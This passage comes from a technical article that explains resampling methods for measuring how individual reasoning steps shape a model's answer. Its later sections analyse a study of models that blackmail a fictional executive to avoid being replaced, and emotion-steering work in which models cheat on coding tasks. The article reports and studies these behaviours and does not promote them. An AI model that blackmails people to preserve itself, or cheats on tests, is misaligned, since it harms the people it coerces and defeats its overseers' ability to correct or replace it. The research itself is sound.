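$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\big],$$

where $\not\approx$ stands for "differs in meaning from". In the example, this compares 40% with 90% and gives 0.75 nats, about eight times the unfiltered score.

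The paper's appendix suggests that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat. The example suggests the opposite. As long as similar sentences lead to similar answers, the repeats make the two distributions more alike and lower the score. The lower score is still meaningful, because it reflects how much the outcome depended on the model happening to write this sentence. That dependence is smaller when the model adopts the same plan 70% of the time anyway. The filtered score reflects what would have happened if the model had done something else, however unlikely that was.

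To decide which replacements differ in meaning, Bogdan and colleagues used the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, and sentences on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the sentences are, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. The paper describes this threshold both as the median over all pairs of sentences in the dataset and as the median over pairs of an original and its replacement. The second description is more plausible, because two sentences picked at random from different problems would rarely be so similar. If it is correct, about half of all replacements count as different.

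Replacements pass the filter more often for some sentences than for others. When the model expresses doubt or makes a plan, it often writes something quite different on a second try. In the middle of a calculation, the text so far largely determines what comes next, so fewer replacements pass. If only 4 of 100 pass, the "without" distribution rests on four rollouts, and a single rollout moves it by 25 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass. Those few may also be unusual. If the model abandons an addition halfway through to try something else, the rollout may already have been unlikely to go well, and the score then partly reflects the strange replacement rather than the value of the addition.

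Similar embeddings also don't guarantee the same meaning. "March has 31 days, so 28 remain" and "March has 31 days, so 27 remain" differ by only one number, and a small embedding model will probably rate them as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the rollout with the wrong number as a repeat, even though a wrong number is the most important alternative to compare a calculation against. In the rollouts that remain, the model wrote something else first and may well have done the calculation correctly afterwards. This could make calculations look less important than they are, although such errors may be too rare in most traces for the effect to be large.

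The filter checks only the sentence that replaces the original. Macar and colleagues, who use counterfactual importance as their baseline, object that the removed idea can reappear later in the same rollout. In the date example, a model might start with day numbers, lose track, and count the months after all. The filter would still keep that rollout and treat it as one without the plan.

### Why the problems could be neither easy nor hopeless

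In the June 2025 version of the paper, Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on output from its much larger R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer, which gave them 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences. They set top-p to 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so the rollouts exclude the most improbable continuations.

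The middling difficulty is essential to the method. If a model solves a problem in 99 of 100 attempts, nearly every rollout ends in the same answer wherever it starts, and there is almost no variation for any sentence to explain. We can put this more exactly. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer before the model has written anything. This chance moves up and down as the model writes, and at the end of the trace it is either 1 or 0. Averaged over everything the model might write next, it always stays where it is, because the current chance already takes all those continuations into account. It follows that the squared changes along a trace add up, on average, to

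$$p(1 - p).$$

For a problem that the model solves half the time, this is 0.25, and at the edges of the chosen range it is about 0.19. For a problem solved 99% or 1% of the time, it is about 0.01, so the sentences of an average trace have a twenty-fifth as much movement in total as they do for a problem solved half the time. A problem that the model always or never solves would also leave Bogdan and colleagues without one of the two traces they wanted.

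This choice of problems limits how far the scores generalize. A sentence that redirects the model on a problem it could easily get wrong may do nothing on one it usually solves. The sample is also small, with only ten problems, all in mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on the same problems with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, again using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Accuracy rose and fell along these traces in a similar way, with sharp changes at certain sentences. This is some evidence that the results extend to other models, but DeepSeek trained both models to imitate R1, so they may well reason in similar ways. The method transfers easily to other subjects. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* adapts the code to legal reasoning and scores each sentence by whether resampling it switches the verdict between guilty and innocent.

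Bogdan and colleagues also left out the end of each trace, after the model had converged on an answer. They counted the model as converged when more than 98% of rollouts from every later point gave the same answer. The scores after that point would all be close to zero.

### The number 66666 in binary

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has. The answer is $3 + 4 \times 4 = 19$. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 contributes only three, because 6 is 0110 in binary and we don't write a zero at the front of a number. Counting that zero gives the tempting but wrong answer, $5 \times 4 = 20$.

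In the right-answer trace, the model heads for 20. It counts the digits in step 6, multiplies in step 8 and states the result again in step 11. In step 12 it hesitates, and writes that it should make sure, either by converting the number or by checking for a leading zero. Step 13 then reads: "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", followed by the idea of finding how many bits that value needs. The model carries this out over the next 28 steps. It expands the number in powers of 16,

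$$6 \times 65{,}536 + 6 \times 4{,}096 + 6 \times 256 + 6 \times 16 + 6 = 419{,}430,$$

and recalls that a number $N$ has $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$ bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. Since

$$2^{18} = 262{,}144 < 419{,}430 < 524{,}288 = 2^{19},$$

the logarithm lies between 18 and 19, and the number has $18 + 1 = 19$ bits.

Across rollouts, accuracy falls steadily from step 6 to step 12 and rises sharply at step 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answering does not detect this rise because step 13 contains no arithmetic or answer, and the only answer written down by then is 20. The step matters because it leads the model to start a calculation that gives the right result almost mechanically.

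Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of step 13, with the outcome of each rollout.

| What the model wrote instead | Final answer |
|---|---|
| The first digit is 6, which is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| It will try converting the number to decimal first | Right |
| It will convert the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| It will think about the conversion process | Wrong |
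| It will convert the number step by step | Right |

In the first of these, the model writes down the fact that gives 19, a six with a zero in front, and still gets the problem wrong. Step 12 had already mentioned a leading zero, yet according to Bogdan and Macar the alternatives to step 13 typically led to wrong answers. Someone reading the trace might reasonably have picked step 12 as the turning point, because the model doubts its answer and names the mistake there. Bogdan and Macar argue that reading a trace this way often misses the most important sentences. Each row of the table is a single rollout, so it shows how the alternatives can turn out but gives little evidence of how often each succeeds.

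The second row also shows how the filter can make the opposite mistake from the one in the example with 28 and 27. Converting the number to decimal is the same plan as step 13, stated in different and fewer words. If its similarity to step 13 falls below 0.8, the filter keeps this rollout in the comparison group, where it raises the accuracy "without" the plan and makes step 13 look less important. Step 13 would probably score even higher if the filter treated the two as the same plan.

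The model first reaches 19 in step 41 but continues reasoning. It compares this with its earlier answer of 20, considers a possible error in the conversion, repeats the whole calculation and gets 419,430 again. In step 66 it suggests that leading zeros don't count, but two steps later it returns to 20, and in step 71 it still hasn't settled on an answer. Step 73 was the first step after which all rollouts from every later point ended in the right answer. A forced answer after step 41 would very likely have been 19, since the model had just written it, but resampling shows that the outcome was still not quite certain for about another thirty steps.

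The model questions its 19 bits only because they conflict with the 20 bits it wrote before step 13. Bogdan and Macar's claim that step 13 determines the content of all later sentences is therefore too strong. Step 8, which introduces the 20, is an error that the model eventually repairs. A low score for a sentence like it could mean that the sentence did no harm, or that the model usually undoes the harm. Bogdan and colleagues' score can't separate these cases, and they acknowledge that they did not formally study error correction.

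### From one step to a later one

The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects the rest of the trace. For a sentence $S_i$ and a later sentence $S_j$ in the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues define

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_j) = P\big(S_j \in_\approx \{S_i, \dots, S_M\}\big) - P\big(S_j \in_\approx \{T_i, \dots, T_N\} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i\big).$$

The first set contains the sentences of a rollout that keeps $S_i$, and the second contains those of a rollout that replaces it. The symbol $\in_\approx$ means that the rollout contains a match for $S_j$, which is any sentence whose similarity to $S_j$ is above 0.8. The score is the share of rollouts with a match when $S_i$ is present, minus the share when the model wrote something different in its place. A score of 0.3 means that $S_i$ makes a sentence like $S_j$ 30 percentage points more likely, and a negative score means that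 $S_i$ makes one less likely.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out the condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ and uses every rollout that starts before $S_i$. That would make the scores smaller, especially for sentences the model nearly always writes, for the same reason that repeats lower the resampling importance.

Their example is a trace from another problem, which the model gets wrong. A book has pages numbered from 1 to 488, and the question is how many more 4s than 8s the page numbers contain. The model counts 187 fours and 98 eights and answers 89. The right answer is 90. The model counted 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49.

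| Earlier step | Later step | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12: plan to count the 4s in the units place | 16: start with the 4s | +0.39 |
| 39: add up the 4s to get 187 | 83: check the hundreds place again | −0.22 |
| 63: subtract to get 89 | 64: remark that the difference seems large | +0.24 |
| 64: that remark | 65: decide to go through every step again | +0.32 |
| 83: check the hundreds place again | 90: give the final answer | +0.41 |

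The remark in step 64 led to a lot of rechecking, which takes up much of the last third of the trace, but none of it found the missing four. The negative score means that the model was less likely to go back and check one part of the total for the 4s after writing that total out neatly.

These are total effects, so they include influence that passes through intermediate steps. Subtracting to get 89 makes the decision in step 65 more likely by 0.17, and some of that increase presumably comes through the remark in step 64. The smallest scores that Bogdan and colleagues mention, 0.06 to 0.12, could easily be due to chance with 100 rollouts on each side.

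A longer rollout also has more chances to contain a match, because it has more sentences. Anything that keeps the model writing will therefore seem to promote many later sentences, particularly stock phrases such as "let me check". The remark in step 64 raised the probability of five later steps, all expressions of doubt or checks, by 0.25 to 0.32. It may have prompted each of those steps, or it may only have kept the model from stopping, since such steps tend to appear when the model keeps writing. Counting matches only within a fixed number of sentences after $S_i$ would help to separate these two explanations.

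## How large is a step's effect, and how many reruns does it take to know?

The most direct measure of a step's effect is how much it changes the model's chance of reaching a given answer. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, this change is called the advantage. Du and colleagues apply it to chains of thought by treating each step as an action. In one of their examples, a model working on a geometry problem finds a sign error in the position of a point. This step raises its chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of about 0.42.

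### From value to advantage

The calculation starts with an outcome, such as a correct final answer. The reward $r$ is 1 if a finished trace has that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it earns the reward, and the Q-value is the same probability once the model has also written the next step:

$$V(s_t) = P(r = 1 \mid s_t), \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = P(r = 1 \mid s_t \circ a_t).$$

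The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

For text, the Q-value is the value of the next prefix. If we plot the value at every prefix, each step's advantage is the rise or fall of the curve at that step.

In the earlier version of the date example, rollouts that keep step 1 are right 90% of the time and rollouts that start before it are right 75% of the time, so the advantage of step 1 is 0.15. The 75% includes the 70 rollouts in which the model chose the same plan again. Du and colleagues prove that a comparison with other steps alone would give

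$$\frac{A(s_t, a_t)}{1 - \pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model writes the same step again. Here that is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, the gap between 90% and 40%. They didn't measure this version, because it needs a rule for when two differently worded steps count as the same, which is the difficulty that counterfactual importance runs into with its similarity filter.

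The outcome can be a correct answer or the same answer as the original trace. Du and colleagues call the second version self-advantage and use it by default because it concerns what the model did. It also needs no answer key. The two versions differ only for traces that don't end in the right answer.

The advantages along a trace always add up to the final value minus the starting value. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9, but this trace ends in a wrong answer that only 4% of rollouts reach. If value is the probability of a correct answer, the advantages add up to 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the steps with negative advantages made a correct answer less likely. If value is the probability of this trace's answer, they add up to 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and the steps with positive advantages made this particular mistake more likely. If the trace had ended in the right answer,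 the total would have been only 0.1. There is therefore much more change to attribute to the steps when the answer is unusual than when the model nearly always gives it.

### When advantage and KL divergence disagree

In the earlier example, the probability of one wrong answer fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and that of a second rose from 0.1 to 0.4. The KL divergence was 0.42 nats, but the advantage for a correct answer was zero. The step's self-advantage was +0.3 if the trace ended in the second wrong answer and −0.3 if it ended in the first. So the step didn't change the model's chance of being right, but it may explain which mistake the model made.

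KL divergence also gives more weight than advantage does to changes near certainty. With only two possible answers, raising one answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, and raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 gives 0.17, although the advantage is 0.1 in both cases. A ranking by KL divergence will therefore tend to favor steps that make a likely answer nearly certain.

### Steps the model would have written anyway

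In the earlier true-or-false example, a strong model always gets the required step right, so the step has zero advantage. That score is reasonable if we want to know why this run succeeded when others failed, because a step that every run gets right can't explain the difference.

The objection to calling this score "importance" is that people read "zero importance" as "safe to remove". *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots the same value curve, which it calls "potential", and points out that a flat stretch may contain a long multiplication that the model does reliably but still has to do. Cutting the flat parts to shorten the trace would remove the multiplication too. Pure filler also has zero advantage, so the score can't distinguish it from the multiplication. Du and colleagues call such steps "uninformative", which is fair if it means that they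 tell us nothing new about how the trace will end. The rollouts can't show that these steps are unimportant, because none of them tests what happens when the model has to continue without a step's result.

### The error in fifty rollouts

Nobody can observe a value directly. Du and colleagues estimate it as the share of 50 rollouts that earn the reward. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error of a share of $N$ rollouts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or about 0.07 for $p = 0.5$ and $N = 50$. An advantage is the difference between two such shares, which makes its standard error larger:

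$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{50}} = 0.1.$$

A step with no effect at all will therefore seem to change the probability by more than 0.1 about a third of the time.

How many rollouts would be enough? The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real change 80% of the time. To keep false alarms at 5%, the test has to ignore differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. With 50 rollouts on each side, that is a change of 0.28. Solving for the number of rollouts needed to detect a change $d$ gives

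$$N = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

which is 392 rollouts on each side for $d = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$. The estimates are less noisy when the outcome is nearly certain or nearly impossible. At $p = 0.1$, 50 rollouts can detect a change of about 0.17.

The errors also come in pairs, because each set of rollouts is used to assess both the step before it and the step after it. If too many rollouts from one prefix end well by chance, the last step in that prefix looks helpful and the next step looks harmful. In a plot of advantages, this looks like a good idea followed by a bad one.

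Testing every step produces false alarms. If none of the 300 steps in a trace matters, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about 15 of them. Corrections such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in effect require stronger evidence when there are more tests and few of them stand out. But the estimates are too noisy to meet that requirement. In simulations by Du and colleagues, the corrected test detected a true jump of 0.2 less than 5% of the time.

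### Pooling neighboring steps

Changepoint detection is a better approach because the value often stays about the same for many steps. It looks for places where a series jumps from one level to another and treats everything between two jumps as repeated measurements of the same level. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) had already applied it to rollouts, token by token. In one example, GPT-3.5 is answering a question about an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, is the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model begins to write Mia Sara instead. From then on, almost every continuation ends in that wrong answer.

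Du and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides the value curve into level segments. If $K$ of the $N$ rollouts in a segment earn the reward, then $\hat{p} = K/N$ is the segment's level, and its cost is

$$-\big[K \ln \hat{p} + (N - K) \ln(1 - \hat{p})\big].$$

The cost measures how poorly a single level fits the rollouts. PELT finds the division with the lowest total cost, and each boundary adds a fixed penalty to keep PELT from splitting the curve at every small fluctuation. Du and colleagues set the penalty by simulating flat curves and choosing the smallest value at which PELT placed a boundary in at most 2% of them. The penalty was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and dataset.

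Suppose 20 prefixes in a row each have 25 successes in 50 rollouts, and the next 20 each have 30. The negative log-likelihood is 1,376.3 if all 40 form one segment and 1,366.2 if they are split in the middle. The split lowers it by about 10, which is more than a penalty of 6, so PELT places a boundary there. With only one prefix on each side, the split would lower it by just 0.5, and PELT would miss the jump in success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 because each level would have 50 rollouts instead of 1,000.

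Du and colleagues keep a boundary only if the jump there exceeds 0.1 with at least 95% probability and the data place the boundary at one specific step. They call the step at such a boundary consequential. Under self-advantage, PELT found 17,310 boundaries, of which 10,061 passed the size test and 7,563 passed both tests. The median jump at the boundaries they kept was about 0.31.

To check these labels, they selected steps using half of the rollouts and measured the same steps again using the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps passed again, which is strong evidence that the labeled jumps are real. Only 10–36% of the steps flagged by comparing each prefix with the next passed again.

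A stable label is weaker evidence about which step caused the effect, because a gradual climb in value can also produce one. In simulations where the value rose evenly over five steps, the procedure gave a consequential label 81% of the time, even though no single step had caused the rise. Such climbs may occur in up to 13% of the thinking model's self-advantage curves and in 4–6% of the non-thinking models' curves. In a long trace, it is therefore safer to read a consequential label as pointing to a step or its close neighbors.

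### What the rollouts cost

The *Thought Anchors* traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, and Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. If a rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, it averages half the trace, or 2,100 tokens. One trace then needs

$$144 \times 100 \times 2{,}100 \approx 30 \text{ million tokens},$$

about 7,000 times its own length. The table gives the cost of the same trace for other levels of precision, assuming that each step is tested separately and the probability is near 0.5.

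| Smallest change that the test detects 80% of the time | Rollouts per prefix | Tokens for one trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 44 | 13 million |
| 0.20 | 98 | 30 million |
| 0.10 | 392 | 119 million |
| 0.05 | 1,568 | 474 million |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as much compute. Doubling the length of the trace also quadruples the compute, because there are twice as many starting points and each rollout is twice as long. This is why such studies use few problems and small models. Du and colleagues dropped the 19% of thinking-mode traces that had more than 600 steps.

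Sampling at each token instead of each sentence isn't necessarily more expensive if the text is short. Bigelow and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each plausible alternative to each token, which took about a million tokens per response and cost $2 at the GPT-3.5 price they paid. At that price, the 30 million tokens above would cost about $60 for one trace.

### How many steps are consequential

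Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, which range from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME, and sampled ten traces per problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They treated each paragraph of a trace as one step. They ran all three models with thinking mode off, then repeated the experiment with it on for the smallest model on three of the benchmarks.

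For the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential without thinking and about 0.5% with it. The drop is mostly due to the longer traces that thinking produces. As shown earlier, the squared changes in the probability of a correct answer add up to $p(1-p)$ on average, which is never more than 0.25. A change of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so a trace can contain at most 25 such steps on average, however long it is. Traces had an average of about 1.3 consequential steps without thinking and 0.8 with it, though on different mixes of problems.

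The 2% also covers only steps that passed a strict test. The procedure finds a jump of 0.15 only about half the time, and it discards real jumps that it can't locate exactly, so the true share of steps that change the probability by more than 0.1 is probably somewhat higher. Nearly every trace on the AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while far fewer did on GSM8K, where the model usually answers correctly whatever steps it writes.

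### What a high starting value means

Whole curves are more informative than counts. Du and colleagues call the chance of a correct answer at a step high if it is confidently above 0.5, which takes at least 32 successes in 50 rollouts. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of traces in which this chance was high at every step from 24% to 61%. Going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without thinking raised it from 25% to 39%. Most of the increase came from the group in which the chance had never been high.

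The missing long traces can't explain this rise. They probably came from harder problems, but even if none of them had been high throughout, the share with thinking would still be about 49%.

Du and colleagues' interpretation is more doubtful. They conclude that thinking and scale work by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the value before the first step comes from rollouts in which the model does all of its reasoning, so a value of 0.9 there means that the model will probably work out the answer and doesn't show that it already has one. If a model carried out a long calculation without mistakes every time, its value would be high throughout, but it might still fail if forced to answer at once. The finding supports the narrower claim that thinking makes success less dependent on any one lucky step.

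Wrong answers develop differently. Only 1–3% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer without thinking, and 12% of those with thinking, were heading for that answer from the start. With thinking, the model reached its wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and through one large jump in 24%. Without thinking, large jumps were slightly more common than gradual shifts.

With 128 rollouts per prefix, Bachmann and colleagues found equally uneven curves in other models on AIME 2024. They prove that, on average, the value can't fall along traces that end in the right answer. But only 15–45% of the individual curves, depending on the model, rose without a clear setback.

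The value sometimes rose most steeply at steps a human wouldn't find hard. In a problem about walking speeds, Qwen2.5-1.5B set up the equations and solved for the speed with little gain in value. The larger gain came when it put that speed back into an equation and added two numbers, a step this small model often got wrong. In another trace, Qwen3-0.6B made no progress until the end, then correctly guessed 80. The guess gets nearly all the advantage in that trace, although the model wrote that its reasoning didn't support the answer. Late jumps of this kind occurred in 20% of the traces analyzed from Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none from Qwen3-32B.

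### The same estimate as a training label

Before anyone used rollouts to explain traces, researchers used them to estimate values as labels for process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer. These models need many examples of good and bad steps, and paying people to label them is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead had a second model complete each partial solution eight times, and labeled the latest step by how many of those completions reached the known answer. Training Mistral-7B with rewards from the resulting model raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

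Du and colleagues describe this label as mathematically equivalent to advantage, but the published formula gives the Q-value because it doesn't subtract the value before the step. A step that adds nothing to a solution already bound to succeed therefore gets a label near 1, although its advantage is zero. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that process rewards should be advantages for this reason, and that the rollouts should come from a model other than the one being trained.

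With eight completions, the standard error of a single label can reach 0.18. Wang and colleagues mostly trained on a cruder label, which counts a step as good if any of the eight completions succeeds. A step that leaves only a 10% chance of success would be labeled good 57% of the time. Such errors matter less in training, where the reward model can average over some 440,000 solutions, than in attribution, which concerns one step in one trace. Later, *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) kept more of the information by using the fraction of successful completions as the training target.

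More completions would not remove the other source of error, which is that the label measures the completing model's chance of success rather than whether the step is correct (*SCAN*, 2025). If the model notices and repairs a mistake, the mistaken step will get a high score, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct for. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than labels from human annotators or from language models that judge the steps directly. For attribution, this dependence on the model is not a problem as long as the same model writes the trace and the rollouts. Du and colleagues insist on using the same model because a step that leads one model to the right answer may not help another.

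Process reward models need labels only up to the first wrong step, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) finds that step by binary search. If no rollout from the middle of a solution succeeds, the error is probably in the first half, and the search continues there. For 144 steps, this takes about eight sets of rollouts instead of 144. The search works when a solution is sound up to some point and can't be recovered afterward. Attribution can't use this shortcut, because a value curve can fall, recover and fall again, and the search would miss most of those turns.

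## What if the model writes a removed step again, or ignores an inserted one?

Replacing a sentence and letting the model continue is a fair test of that sentence's effect only if the change lasts. The model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later, and the score then understates how much the idea matters. Macar and colleagues address this by removing the idea repeatedly until it stops reappearing. The model may also ignore or correct a sentence supplied by an experimenter, because it would not have written anything like it at that point. To address this, they choose replacements from the model's own samples.

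### Removing an idea until it stays away

In the date example, suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it counts the months and 40% of the time when it never does. In 30 of 100 new rollouts, it opens with day numbers instead, but in 18 of those it later goes back to counting the months. About 16 of these 18 rollouts and 5 of the other 12 end in the right answer, so the 30 together are right 70% of the time. Counterfactual importance checks only the first replacement sentence, so it compares this 70% with 90% and gives 0.15 nats. Comparing 40% with 90% gives the 0.75 nats calculated earlier, about five times as much.

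Macar and colleagues call an idea's tendency to come back its resilience, and measure it as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has returned. Add one to the count, cut the new text just before the returning sentence, and sample again from there.
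4. Stop when no sentence passes the threshold, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds. The count is the resilience score.

If an idea has the same chance $r$ of returning after every removal, its average score is $r/(1-r)$. A score of 1 then corresponds to a 50% chance of returning each time, and a score of 4 to an 80% chance. Low scores are slightly ambiguous because an idea that never returns scores 0 under this procedure, but 1 under the paper's other definition of resilience, which is the number of interventions needed to get rid of an idea.

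The threshold is the median cosine similarity, presumably between original sentences and their replacements. If it were the median over arbitrary pairs of sentences, half of all sentences would count as repeating the idea, and hardly any rollout would be free of it. Step 3 cuts at the closest match instead of the first, so an earlier, looser restatement of the idea can stay in the text that the model continues from.

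### Counting only the rollouts without the idea

The revised measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, is

$$\text{importance}_{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\big].$$

Here $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of a rollout that starts just before $S_i$, and $\forall j \ge i$ means "for every position from $i$ onward". Counterfactual importance has the same form but requires only that $T_i$, the first new sentence, differ in meaning from the original. In the example, counterfactual importance uses all 30 rollouts that open with day numbers, while the revised measure uses only the 12 that never return to the months.

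With only twelve rollouts, a 40% success rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Du and colleagues already object to this kind of noise in the older measure, and the revised measure discards even more rollouts.

More rollouts would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't help if the 12 are unusual. The example has so far assumed that these differ from the other 18 only in lacking the plan, but a model might go back to counting months because the day numbers weren't working out. Suppose the day numbers work out in only 12 of the 30 rollouts, and the model switches to counting months in the other 18. The 12 rollouts without the plan would then all be right, and the measure would suggest that counting months lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%. But a model that couldn't switch to counting months would be right only 40% of the time.

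Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, which arises when an analysis selects cases by something that happened after the intervention and partly because of it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes a similar bias in language models that judge which step of a coding agent's run was responsible for the outcome. Judges that see the whole run, including what followed from each step, blame later steps.

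Repeated removal can avoid much of this bias if it is used to produce the comparison group, not only to find rollouts that qualify. When the model returns to the months, as it does in 18 rollouts, repeated removal cuts the rollout at that point and makes the model continue some other way. The rollouts in which day numbers went badly therefore stay in the comparison. Read literally, the formula describes discarding the 18 rollouts instead. Macar and colleagues say that they use the resilience analysis to "identify" rollouts without the idea, so it's unclear how much their scores depend on selection and how much on repeated removal. The example shows that the two can give very different results.

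### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to Anthropic's test of whether models misbehave when faced with replacement. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the inbox that the company will wipe it within minutes, that only one executive can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him.

The study used four open models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge model (GPT-4.1-mini) sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, noting the urgency, finding leverage, making a plan, or stating a wish to survive.

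Sentences of the last kind, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals. By the calculation above, they still came back at least half the time, so they were easy to remove only compared with other kinds of sentence. Their revised importance was between about 0.001 and 0.003 nats. With only two outcomes, each with a probability near 50%, that would be a change of two to four percentage points.

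These figures are too small to come from comparing two sets of 100 rollouts with an evenly balanced outcome, since two such sets sampled from the same prefix would differ by about 0.01 nats by chance alone. The scores probably reflect pooling across many sentences, or outcomes that were nearly certain with or without the sentence. Either way, the study found no sign that these sentences matter much.

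Planning sentences were harder to remove than other kinds and had higher revised importance. The older measure had rated all kinds of sentence about equally important, so the difference depends on excluding the rollouts in which the removed idea returns. For planning sentences, that exclusion itself produces part of the difference, because a model can hardly blackmail someone without writing that it will threaten him. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts end in blackmail whether or not a particular planning sentence is present, and all 60 state the plan somewhere. Excluding every rollout that states the plan leaves 40 rollouts, none with blackmail. The blackmail rate then appears to fall from 60% to zero, even though removing the sentence had no effect.

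The result for self-preservation is more reliable. Selection could hide a real effect only if it happened to shift the outcome by about the same amount in the opposite direction. The labeling rules also made a null result less likely, because they counted a plan that emphasized survival as self-preservation, not planning. Macar and colleagues also added self-preservation sentences to traces, a test that doesn't depend on which ideas return later. This changed the blackmail rate very little, whether the sentences came from the model's own samples or from elsewhere.

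### Stated and unstated motives

Writing "my primary goal is survival" therefore did little to make these models blackmail anyone. A reader who thought the trace went wrong at that sentence and deleted it would usually get the same outcome.

Macar and colleagues go further and suggest that the sentences are closer to post-hoc rationalization, but their data fit equally well with the sentences describing a real motive without strengthening it, as in the earlier example of a model that admits to following the professor. Deleting "my primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and their effect on the model can still shape every later sentence. To test the motive itself, a researcher would have to change the emails so that the assistant is in no danger and see whether the blackmail stops.

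The researchers call this part of their work a null finding and say that it doesn't settle whether self-preservation occurs in current models. They still consider it informative, because a model reasoning through a complicated situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. This argument is stronger for plans than for motives, because a model has to keep track of the parts of a plan, while a general motive to avoid shutdown may affect it without being written down.

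Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides some evidence that unwritten states can affect behavior in this way. The researchers identified activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words, then used them to steer the model. An early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time in a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. In coding tasks that the model could not solve honestly, strengthening "desperate" also led to more cheating, sometimes while the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

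Deleting sentences from such a trace would not reveal the cause, because no sentence mentions it. Steering shows what a pattern can do when amplified, but it shows less about how much the pattern contributes in an ordinary run. The "desperate" pattern did spike without steering when the model reasoned about how little time was left and decided to blackmail, though desperation differs from a wish to survive, and this model was not one of the four in the other study.

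### Sentences from outside the trace

The second problem concerns text inserted into a trace. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues planted are mostly off-policy.

To compare off-policy and on-policy insertions, the researchers tried to dissuade models from blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another. They inserted sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns, possible consequences or alternatives, or that told the model to pause or question its approach. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's traces or the same model's other traces. For the on-policy version, they sampled possible next sentences from the model and kept those close in meaning to the intended one. They placed the sentences at the five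 positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance.

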